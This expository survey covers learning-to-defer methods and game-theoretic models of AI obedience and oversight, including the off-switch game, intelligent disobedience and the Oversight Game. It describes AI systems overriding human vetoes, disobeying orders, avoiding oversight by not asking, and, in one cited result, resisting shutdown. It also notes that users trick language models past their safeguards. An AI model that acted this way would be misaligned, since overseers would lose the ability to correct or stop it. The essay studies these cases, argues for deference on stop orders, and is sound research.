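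The expert's winnings would be informative if the better machine's payout rate also depended on which side it was on. If it paid out 90% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, seeing the expert win once would raise the learner's probability that the left machine is better to 60%.

In the experiments by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the learner could update its beliefs from its own result or the expert's, but not both at once. It picked the source it expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the best action. When the best action had the same payoffs in every world, a learner that used only the expert's results never improved, while one that could choose its source relied, correctly, on its own results. When the payoffs differed, choosing the source each time reduced early losses by 12% and 8% compared with always using one source or the other.

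These learners assumed that the expert was playing the best machine. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the learner can still find the best action, but more slowly. But if a dishonest expert sends misleading results often enough, the learner becomes "confidently wrong", and more data from the expert makes it more certain of its mistake.

To prevent this, Jarne Ornia and colleagues have the learner jointly estimate which world it is in and how often the expert plays each machine. The learner then trusts the expert less if the expert wins less than the learner would expect from its own experience. The method assumes that the expert can't invent results and that its habits don't change.

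Feng and colleagues' system, BaRe-Mem, starts by giving every adviser a 50% chance of being right. Each time somebody checks an answer, it adjusts its estimates using the source of the answer and the central model's internal representations of the question and the answer. We write $\kappa$ for its estimate of the central model's chance of being right.

To compare consulting with answering alone, BaRe-Mem uses the trust $T$ that it has in its most reliable adviser on the question. It estimates the model's accuracy with advice as

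$$A(T) = T\rho + (1-T)(\kappa-\delta),$$

where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice and $\delta$ is how much accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. The model uses advice if $A(T)$ is at least $\kappa$. When advice can both help and harm, this means that trust must reach

$$T^* = \frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta-\kappa}.$$

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with trustworthy advice and 50% with bad advice. Then $\delta$ is 0.2 and the threshold is $0.2/0.4$, or one half. With trust at 80%, the model's expected accuracy with advice is 82%. With trust at 30%, it is 62%, so the model does better alone.

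| Accuracy alone (%) | With trustworthy advice (%) | With bad advice (%) | Trust needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 90 | 30 | 67 |
| 85 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

A model needs to be more selective if bad advice easily misleads it, or if it is already good and so has less to gain.

BaRe-Mem learns $\rho$ and $\delta$ from earlier questions on which the model asked for advice and someone checked the result. Feng and colleagues tested the formula by sorting questions into 16 groups by how much it predicted advice would help. The actual benefit rose with the predicted benefit and changed from loss to gain at about the predicted point. Checking about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough for a clear improvement over checking none.

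The trust estimate depends partly on the content of each adviser's answer, so it can be calculated only after the advisers have answered. The formula is therefore a way to decide whether to rely on advice, although Feng and colleagues describe it as deciding whether to consult. It can protect the model from bad answers, but the advisers still have to be asked.

### Learning to yield without having met the expert

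BaRe-Mem can build up a record of its advisers, but a controller may have no such record when it first needs help. Danesh and colleagues built the YRC-Bench benchmark to study this problem. A novice first masters a set of training tasks alone. In the test, it faces harder or unfamiliar versions alongside an expert it has never worked with, so it has to learn from the training tasks when to yield control and when to reclaim it.

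Danesh and colleagues' solution is to rehearse with stand-ins for the novice and the expert. They train a weakened copy of the novice, which does badly on the training tasks, and let the real novice act as the expert. They then choose the yielding policy that works best for this pair. Methods that used this rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments, which included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms.

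The overall results were still poor. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, and no method was best in more than three environments. Policies trained directly on the test conditions served as a ceiling. In the five robot-arm tasks, even the worst of these policies beat the best ordinary method by 14% to 40%.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced one part of the best method at a time. Knowing exactly how each candidate policy would perform in the test helped little in most environments, but better candidates improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The usual candidates yield control whenever a measure of confidence or familiarity crosses a threshold, and no threshold makes such a simple rule good enough.

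Among the policies trained on the test conditions, those given the situation itself generally did better than those given only the novice's internal signals, such as how evenly it spread its probabilities over actions. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a novice trained only to work alone doesn't develop a usable measure of its own uncertainty. However, simple rules based on the novice's confidence came close to the best achievable result in a few environments, including one where the novice had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

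These results don't show whether constant reliance on the expert ever did worse than the novice alone before subtracting a penalty for help. Danesh and colleagues' score covers penalties from one sixth of the expert's average reward per step up to all of it, and they report no comparison without a penalty. Over that range, an expert who is always in control keeps an average of about 42% of its reward, so a novice that gets half the expert's reward would score higher. It would be surprising if the expert had done worse without a penalty, because most of the experts had trained on the test tasks and the novices had not.

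### The comparison that an obedient controller never sees

A controller that wants to know whether to obey in state $s$ needs to estimate the benefit

$$B(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid s, \text{obey}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid s, \text{act alone}].$$

A controller that always obeys collects evidence only about the first score. In the made-up machines that illustrated Strategy, the obedient controller's records show that it is doing badly but contain no evidence that another opening move would have been better.

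This problem is much milder in prediction. A controller that adopts the expert's forecast of a temperature can still compare its own forecast with the actual temperature, and so learn how accurate it is. Montreuil and colleagues' method needs no bonus for trying its own prediction, because it receives that prediction's loss in every round. Mozannar and Sontag's training data contain both the correct answer and the expert's answer for every example, and BaRe-Mem can score all the candidates once somebody has checked the question.

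Actions are different because they change what happens. If a supervisor tells a car to stay in its lane and it obeys, nobody finds out whether changing lanes would have been safe. If she tells it to change lanes and it hits something, the crash reveals her mistake. The car's records therefore show her reckless errors but not her overcautious ones. Bail records similarly don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

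The direct remedy is for the controller to act alone occasionally, though this causes some extra mistakes at first. In the earlier example, the controller is right 60% of the time in common states and the oracle 95%. In rare states, the controller is right 90% of the time and the oracle 10%. Suppose the controller can tell the two kinds of state apart but hasn't yet learned whether it or the oracle is more accurate in each. Over 1,000 decisions, it acts alone on a random 5%, or about 40 in common states and 10 in rare ones. It loses 14 correct decisions in the common states and gains 8 in the rare ones, a net loss of 6. But it learns to stop obeying the oracle in rare states, which adds 160 correct decisions in every later 1,000.

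That result depends on the gap between 90% and 10% being large enough to show up in ten trials. If the oracle were right 85% of the time in the rare states, the controller would need about 144 trials there to make the difference twice its standard error. At the same rate of experimenting, that would take 14,400 decisions. The small gap also makes the delay less harmful, because the controller loses only 1 correct decision in 100 by obeying. The delay matters more if the rare states are emergencies, where a small difference in accuracy is important and a random trial could be disastrous.

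Learning when to ask is even harder in long tasks. Each trial runs to the end of the task, and a single good or bad result doesn't show which of the controller's decisions made the difference.

How a method handles the missing data also affects how many trials it needs. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study a system that picks an expert and also picks what extra information to buy for that expert. During training it may buy the information for only a share $\rho$ of the records. A standard remedy is to give the bought records more weight, by a factor of $1/\rho$. They show that the resulting estimate of the average cost $\bar c$ has a variance, multiplied by the number of records, of

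$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\rho} + \Big(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\Big)(C-\bar c)^2,$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the expert errs with the extra information and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is a fixed upper limit on cost. The second part remains even if the expert's errors never vary, because the estimate moves with the number of records that happened to include the information.

Suppose the expert errs 20% of the time, $C$ is 1.1 and there are no fees. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points if the information is obtained for all of them and 9.4 points if it is obtained for a tenth of them. A plain average over that tenth has a standard error of about 4 points.

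Montreuil and colleagues do better by using a reference expert whose result is known on every record. They estimate how often the other choice errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then average the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the other choice's overall error rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 20\%$. In a prediction task, the controller's own answer could serve as the reference, since the controller can check it every time.

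A designer who can't allow random trials has weaker options. The controller can practise in a simulator, as Danesh and colleagues' novices do, if the simulator models the expert realistically. It can experiment only where mistakes do little harm, though what it learns there may not hold elsewhere. It can also study the times when the oracle was unavailable and it had to act alone, but those times may not be typical. If a supervisor fails to answer because traffic is heavy, for example, the car must act alone in the hardest conditions, and its record will understate its ability.

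### When the oracle or the task changes

An estimate of an adviser's reliability is only useful while it remains accurate. Suppose an adviser has been right on 900 of 1,000 questions and then, after a faulty update, is right only half the time. A controller that averages over the whole record needs another 1,000 answers before its estimate falls to 70%. A controller that uses only the last 100 answers needs about 50. But its estimate is noisier even when the adviser's reliability doesn't change, with a standard error of 3 percentage points instead of 1.

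BaRe-Mem weights every checked answer equally, regardless of age, so its estimates resemble the full average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the expert's habits are fixed. Montreuil and colleagues' method retains what it has learned about an expert that leaves and comes back, but their guarantee requires the returning expert to follow the same pattern as before. Danesh and colleagues leave open how a controller should coordinate with an expert over a long period as conditions change.

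Some of the seven methods that Montreuil and colleagues used for comparison were designed to handle change. One gives old evidence less weight, and two others restart when they detect a shift. One of those two had the highest cost of any method on three of the four data streams. This is weak evidence against forgetting, since the experts for Jena and Delhi were fixed programs and the methods also could not correct answers. But it does suggest that watching for changes can raise the cost when few occur.

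Training may also improve the controller enough that obeying is no longer worthwhile, as in the earlier example, but an obedient controller can't detect this unless it still acts alone sometimes. Likewise, a controller that has stopped asking can't detect when the oracle has improved.

Both controllers therefore need to keep experimenting for as long as change is possible. That conflicts with guarantees like the one for Response-Aware UCB, in which the average loss relative to the best policy shrinks toward zero. A controller that acts against its best estimate on 5% of decisions forever keeps losing performance on those decisions, and if the world never changes, the experiments eventually bring no benefit.

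A precaution that requires no risky actions is to have the controller record its own choice before it sees each of the oracle's answers. If it used to disagree with the oracle on 10% of decisions and now disagrees on 30%, something has changed. The controller can't tell from the disagreements alone whether the change is in itself, the oracle or the task, but it can use them to decide when new trials are worth the risk.

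## How much autonomy to keep when an overseer is available

A controller with a long record of an oracle's mistakes can learn when to disregard the oracle's advice. Such a record is a much weaker reason to act against an overseer who has said no, because an overseer has authority over the controller in addition to giving it information.

### Advice, permission and veto

An overseer who gives advice recommends an action and leaves the decision to the controller, as when a remote supervisor mentions to a car that the left lane is moving faster. If the controller needs her permission, it must not act until she agrees. The car might have to wait for her approval before it crosses a solid line, for example. If she has a veto, the controller may act without hearing from her, but she can stop it, as when a supervisor can halt the car at any moment. The same supervisor can have all three roles for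 different actions.

Almost all the evidence for setting an oracle's answer aside comes from cases where the oracle was giving advice. In Avraham and Mirsky's Strategy automaton, the expert named an action, and the controller would have done better to choose another. In the tests of BaRe-Mem, the advisers proposed checkable answers to questions. None of these experiments tested a controller that went ahead with an action an overseer had forbidden.

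A veto also applies only to decisions where the controller was about to act and the overseer objected. Suppose a controller proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would do damage. A harmless action earns 1 point and a damaging one loses 10. The overseer vetoes 40 of the damaging actions and, because she is cautious, 100 of the harmless ones. Her vetoes are wrong 71% of the time, but they prevent a loss of 400 points and forgo only 100. A controller that ignored any source that was wrong more often than right would override her and end up 300 points worse off.

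It could do even better by overriding only the mistaken vetoes. But it proposed all 140 of these actions, so presumably it judged them all to be good, and it would need new evidence to tell which 40 were dangerous.

Selective overriding also turns the overseer's refusals into advice. If the controller complies only when it agrees with a refusal, the overseer can no longer stop it when the controller is confident but wrong. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which actions the overseer can veto.

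### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a robot that wants what a human wants should let her switch it off. The robot has an action in mind but doesn't know its value to her, while being off is worth 0. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

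Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

If the robot defers to a human who makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, it carries out a good action with probability $0.6(1-e)$ and a bad one with probability $0.4e$. Deferring is therefore worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

Deferring is worth more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4. If the human never errs, deferring is worth 6, because she stops every bad action and no good ones.

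The 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad, which follows from the payoffs. If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, with $p$ at least one half, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p-e)$. Deferring is worth more when $e < 1-p$, so the robot should defer whenever the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the action. A robot that is 90% sure should defer only to a human who is wrong less than 10% of the time.

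Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information can't hurt. The robot treats being switched off as evidence that the action was bad. A switch pressed at random would provide no such evidence. If acting were worth 2 and the switch stopped the robot half the time regardless of the action, waiting would be worth only 1.

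A robot that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn from the human, so it should defer only if the human never makes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer her an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and she would be a very unreliable judge of its driving.

Real people probably don't err at one fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She lets an action of value $U$ go ahead with probability

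$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. With $\beta = 5$, she errs on 45% of the actions worth 1 point and 12% of those worth 10. Her overall error rate would make her look like a worse judge than she is, because most of her mistakes cost little.

They also assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) call both assumptions unrealistic and object that the human in the model isn't a proper player. The arithmetic above uses neither assumption. Wängberg and colleagues also conclude from the original results that a robot that is too unsure of what the human wants defers so often that it is of little use to her.

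### A robot that knows better than its orders

In the off-switch game, somebody has simply given the robot its beliefs about what the human wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that has to learn this from her orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot can choose whether to follow it. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with doing as it is told:

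$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\big].$$

An obedient robot always has an advantage of zero. A robot that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far can have a positive one. Suppose a car's owner almost always picks the quiet road home, but tonight she taps the motorway. If she taps the wrong route on 5% of evenings and really wants the motorway on 1%, the chance that tonight's tap is a slip is

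$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 84\%.$$

A car that takes the quiet road will be right more often than one that obeys.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot that learns what a human wants from her orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided that its model of the human is correct. The two do equally well throughout only if she never gives a wrong order. As the robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they call for the best available action. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to do so because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

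The results change when the robot's model of the human is wrong. In the simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. If the car's model covered only noise and travel time, for example, it would treat its owner's choice of the motorway as a slip whenever she needed the pharmacy beside it, and would disobey her too often.

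Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

A model of a person's preferences can be too simple to explain some of her orders. Suppose a heating system's model assumes that its owner either likes warmth or dislikes it. If she asks for 20 degrees when she could have 15 or 25, neither preference makes 20 the best choice, so the system will treat her request as a mistake.

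Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. Their robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action given those preferences. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

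*Should Robots be Obedient?* concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err towards obedience for now, because a robot's model of something as complicated as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong. That is a good reason, and the paper's simulations may understate it, because each step was independent of the next, so one act of disobedience could do no lasting damage.

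The theory also treats "take the motorway" and "stop" alike. A robot whose model is missing a feature may mistake either order for a slip, and an order to stop is often the only way the human can correct it. This is a reason to exempt stop orders from interpretation. The robot can then treat other orders as evidence of what the human wants, as Milli and colleagues propose, while always stopping when told to.

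### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs are trained to refuse to step in front of traffic, which suggests a different limit on obedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that artificial teammates should also be able to disobey, to a degree that depends on how much autonomy they already have. The table gives her scale and examples.

| Level | Autonomy | Example of disobedience |
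|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None that is intentional |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user dismissed the correction |
| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum refuses to go on because a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing because it detects bleeding |
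| 4 | Acts alone within limits, and people can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission |

The vacuum and the surgical robot stop something from happening, whereas the grammar checker and the warehouse robot override a veto by doing something a person has ruled out. The guide dog that won't step into the road is like the vacuum. It vetoes its handler's movements, so its success is no evidence for letting a machine override the handler's veto. Mirsky writes that at level 1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, which doesn't fit her example of the grammar checker. A user might reject a correction because a phrase that looks like an error in a contract may be there on purpose.

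Refusing to act is usually safer than acting without authority, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. In the off-switch example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the robot loses $c$ points instead of none when it is switched off. She switches the robot off in 42% of cases, so deferring is worth $5 - 0.42c$. If $c$ is more than about 7, the robot does better by acting at once. A veto therefore works best if the designer has given the system a safe way to stop.

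Mirsky also describes a five-step procedure that she developed with Peter Stone for deciding when a machine should disobey. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out what the handler wants now and how she plans to get it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with these goals. If it does, the machine can suggest an alternative, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. For example, a guide robot may see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage. If it proposes another route straight away, it may not have to refuse at the crossing.

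Mirsky would first apply the proposal in settings where the machine and its teammates have exactly the same objectives and where designers have clearly defined how far the machine may act alone. Human designers would keep final control over when it may intervene. She also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey. Users already trick language models into ignoring their safeguards, and a model that may set instructions aside for a good reason gives them another way to try.

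### A game between a handler and a guide

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) turns the guide-dog case into a formal game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower obeys or disobeys. Disobeying blocks the action, so nothing changes. The leader can tell whether an action will immediately reach the goal, but only the follower can tell whether it is harmful. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

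In a single round, the follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey the rest. The leader can then propose an action that reaches the goal, if there is one, knowing that the follower will obey.

Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, groups of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal. In a trap, the follower could keep blocking the leader's harmful actions and earn points forever while the leader makes no progress. According to Hornig and Mirsky, the players will still reach the goal in finite time if a route exists, because the leader can keep proposing the action that leads there until the follower stops blocking it.

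This argument works when the goal is one action away, since the leader can recognize that action, but it is less convincing earlier in the route. Suppose one harmless step leads towards the goal and another leads into a trap, and the leader can't tell them apart. The follower loses a point if it blocks the useful step. But if it then obeys when the leader proposes the other step, it can earn a point for every harmful action the leader goes on to propose, so it can get more reward by entering the trap.

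Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because a designer can then build a guide that deals only with safety. But without that reward, the follower has a reason to prefer the trap. A small reward for progress, or a limit on the points the follower can earn from blocking, would weaken that incentive.

The follower in this game also judges danger perfectly, and its environment doesn't change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and may obey a harmful proposal. They designed the game partly to test how people respond to such a follower, but no experiment has yet done so.

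### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

A controller that often asks its overseer may have reason to ask less. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines when this is safe for the human. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The controller chooses whether to *play* it or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
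|---|---|---|
| Controller plays | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| Controller asks | The proposal goes ahead | The human can replace it or shut the system down |

The human here can't veto a proposal that the controller plays. Overman and Bayati chose this setup to study what would lead a system to submit to oversight when nobody can force it to.

Their main theorem concerns a controller that switches from *ask* to *play* in one state, while the rest of its policy and the human's whole policy stay the same. If the switch doesn't lower the controller's expected score, it doesn't lower the human's expected score either.

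The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the game is a "potential game", which means that a single function $\Phi$ measures how much each player gains or loses by changing its own policy. The players' expected scores are then

$$V^{C} = \Phi + U^{C}, \qquad V^{H} = \Phi + U^{H},$$

where $C$ is the controller and $H$ the human, and neither player's own policy affects its own $U$. When the controller switches to *play*, $U^C$ stays the same, so $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as the controller's score. The change in the human's score is therefore

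$$\Delta V^{H} = \Delta V^{C} + \Delta U^{H}.$$

The other assumption, which they call "ask-burden", is that $\Delta U^H$ isn't negative, so the human loses nothing in this separate part of her score when the controller asks less. If both terms on the right are at least zero, so is their sum.

The ask-burden assumption fails if being asked benefits the overseer, perhaps because the questions keep her informed or maintain her skills. If the controller gains 1 point by playing instead of asking, and she loses 3 points in the part of her score that the controller doesn't share, she is 2 points worse off overall.

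A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, but then their scores are identical, so obviously one can't rise while the other falls. Writing a shared reward that includes everything the human cares about is difficult. In the experiments, the reward consisted of penalties for unsafe actions, asking, and overseeing. If the designer leaves a danger off the list of unsafe actions, the theorem still holds for the score, but the person isn't protected from that danger.

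Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions of their result. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, more autonomy can lower the human's score by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This bound can be loose. In their gridworld, a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\kappa$ of 0.1, the penalty for asking one question, would allow a loss of 40 points, compared with a 50-point penalty for stepping into lava.

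In the gridworld, a system had learned to cross the grid before the researchers added lava to its route. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so she corrected the system by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and the controller ended up asking the human on 28% of steps.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. One language model played the controller and another played the human. On scenarios held out from training, the controller asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate. But in these scenarios, asking and overseeing at a risky step always avoided the danger by design, whereas a real overseer would sometimes miss it.

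### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both players private information, which neither has in the Oversight Game. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the controller knows how good its proposal is. The two still share one reward, and the human still can't stop a proposal that the controller plays.

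In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would probably bring down the stack. The operator on the floor can't see this. By her values, a hazardous grab is worth −840 on average and a safe one +430. She thinks 30% of such grabs are hazardous, so this one looks worthwhile to her:

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

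The overseer would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. If she doesn't treat the robot's question as a sign of danger, she will let the robot go ahead even if it asks. The robot therefore expects asking only to add a penalty of 100 to the loss, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

This is consistent with Overman and Bayati's theorem. Given that the operator trusts the robot whatever it does, both of them do better when the robot plays than when it asks. The theorem compares the robot's options while holding the operator's policy fixed, so it doesn't rule out harm caused by that policy.

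The failure disappears if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then means the operator should stop the grab, however safe she had thought it was. Tong's numbers also show what happens if the robot asks every time. The table gives the average score for an operator with the values above.

| When the robot asks | What the operator does | Average score |
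|---|---|---|
| Never | Has no chance to step in | 49 |
| Every time | Learns nothing from the question, and trusts | −51 |
| Only when it finds a hazard | Stops the grab | 271 |

Always asking is worse than never asking here, even though the operator has done nothing wrong and isn't tired of questions, because a question asked on every grab carries no information about any particular one. Selective asking still beats never asking as long as the robot raises false alarms on fewer than about 60% of safe grabs.

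The robot also doesn't know whether its operator minds the hazard this much. Tong assigns a 50% chance that she would never want to stop the grab. Selective asking still scores 96 points more on average than never asking, and it is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 12% chance that she does mind.

Tong describes two ways for the operator to learn that she should step in. She can learn from accidents, since 90% of hazardous grabs drop something and safe ones never do. Or the robot can ask before a hazardous grab, even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Learning from accidents is acceptable when the worst outcome is a spilled box, but not when the first accident could kill someone. It would be better for the designer to explain beforehand what a question means.

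Private information can also make a system less willing to accept a veto. Overman and Bayati cite a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues (2025) in which private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist being switched off. A robot that knows something the human doesn't may expect her to stop a good action by mistake. If it can tell her what it knows, it may not need to overrule her.

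### Why defer even at a cost

All these results are consistent with the possibility that a controller could perform better by disobeying its overseer. A designer might still want it to defer, even at some loss of performance.

One reason is that the controller judges its own competence. In the off-switch game, the probability $p$ that the action is good is the robot's own estimate. Suppose the robot estimates 90% when the true chance is 60%, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8 and deferring 7, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring would have been worth 4. The robot can't discover this by repeating the calculation, because the mistake is in its estimate of $p$, which a binding veto doesn't depend on.

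A robot can also be too modest. If it believes 60% when the truth is 90%, it defers and earns 7 when acting would have earned 8. In this example, the modest robot loses half as much as the overconfident one, but other numbers could reverse that.

The case for deferring is stronger when some errors can't be undone. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 99% and −500 with probability 1%, perhaps because it might permanently delete somebody's records. Acting is worth $9.9 - 5 = 4.9$. Deferring to a human who errs at rate $e$ is worth $9.9 - 14.9e$, which is better as long as she errs less than 34% of the time. If the loss were only 10, the robot should defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time. The robot is equally confident in both cases, so it can't decide whether to defer from its confidence alone.

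The overseer may also be the source of the goal. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist or an AI was right about a tumor, but no test could show that a person is wrong when she tells a feeding robot she doesn't want any more carrot. She may often be wrong about how to pick up a carrot and almost never wrong about whether she wants one, so a controller that has measured only the first error rate should not use it to overrule her on the second question. The toddler in the car is different because her parents chose the destination.

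Developers face a similar decision when they consider how much freedom to give a new model. Suppose a model does its tasks well in internal tests but doesn't reliably stay within the scope its developer authorized. A developer that withholds the model for this reason gives up the benefits of releasing it. But the developer can still release the model later, while it might be unable to undo what the model did after release.

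Deferring is not always the cautious choice, though. The crew at Überlingen deferred to an air traffic controller who did not know the decisive fact. How well deferring works depends on whom one defers to and on which questions.

### Learned discretion or a fixed rule

A controller with learned discretion decides from experience when to follow the overseer. A precedence rule sets in advance whose instruction wins, as in aviation, where collision-avoidance advisories override instructions from air traffic control. The main advantage of discretion is that the controller can adapt to the overseer. An overseer may be reliable in the morning and careless at night, or good at one kind of task and bad at another, and a rule-writer is unlikely to foresee every such pattern.

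The more a bad action would lose, the more evidence a controller needs before acting on its own judgment in the kind of case where the overseer usually objects. If a good action earns 10 and a bad one loses 10, going ahead is worthwhile only if the controller is right more than half the time. Five successes in a row would be reasonable evidence of that, because a controller that was right only half the time would manage it about 3% of the time. If a bad action loses 500, the controller has to be right more than 98% of the time. It would then need about 150 successes without a failure to reach a similar standard, and each trial would risk losing 500.

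It is therefore reasonable to let a system learn when to follow advice if mistakes do little harm, similar cases come up often, and the right answer soon becomes known. These conditions are common in forecasting and question answering, where most of the successful methods for learning to defer come from. They rarely hold for vetoes, because nobody finds out what a forbidden action would have done.

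A fixed rule is quicker to apply and easier for others to predict, as in aviation, and it suits emergencies that are too rare to learn from. But the rule-writer has to know in advance who will have the decisive fact, and the controller has to recognize when the rule applies. The aviation rule meets both conditions because an advisory is unmistakable and the system that issues it has more recent information about the two aircraft. A rule to obey whoever understands the situation better would still require the controller to judge who that is.

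Fixed rules can also be wrong, and a controller that follows a bad one repeats the mistake every time. Exceptions like those in the aviation rule can limit the damage, but each one gives the controller back some discretion. Exceptions are safest when they depend on something other people can check, such as a stall warning, rather than on the controller's confidence.

The two approaches can work together if they cover different actions. Overman and Bayati mention a proposal by Nayebi (2025) that ranks a system's objectives in strict order, so that it accepts correction even if it is sure of its goals. Under such a ranking, a car could use its own judgment about which lane to take and treat its supervisor's advice as evidence. It would still stop whenever she told it to, even if it was 99% sure she was wrong. It could also refuse an order to pull out in front of a motorcycle, because staying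 in its lane leaves her free to repeat the order once she has looked.
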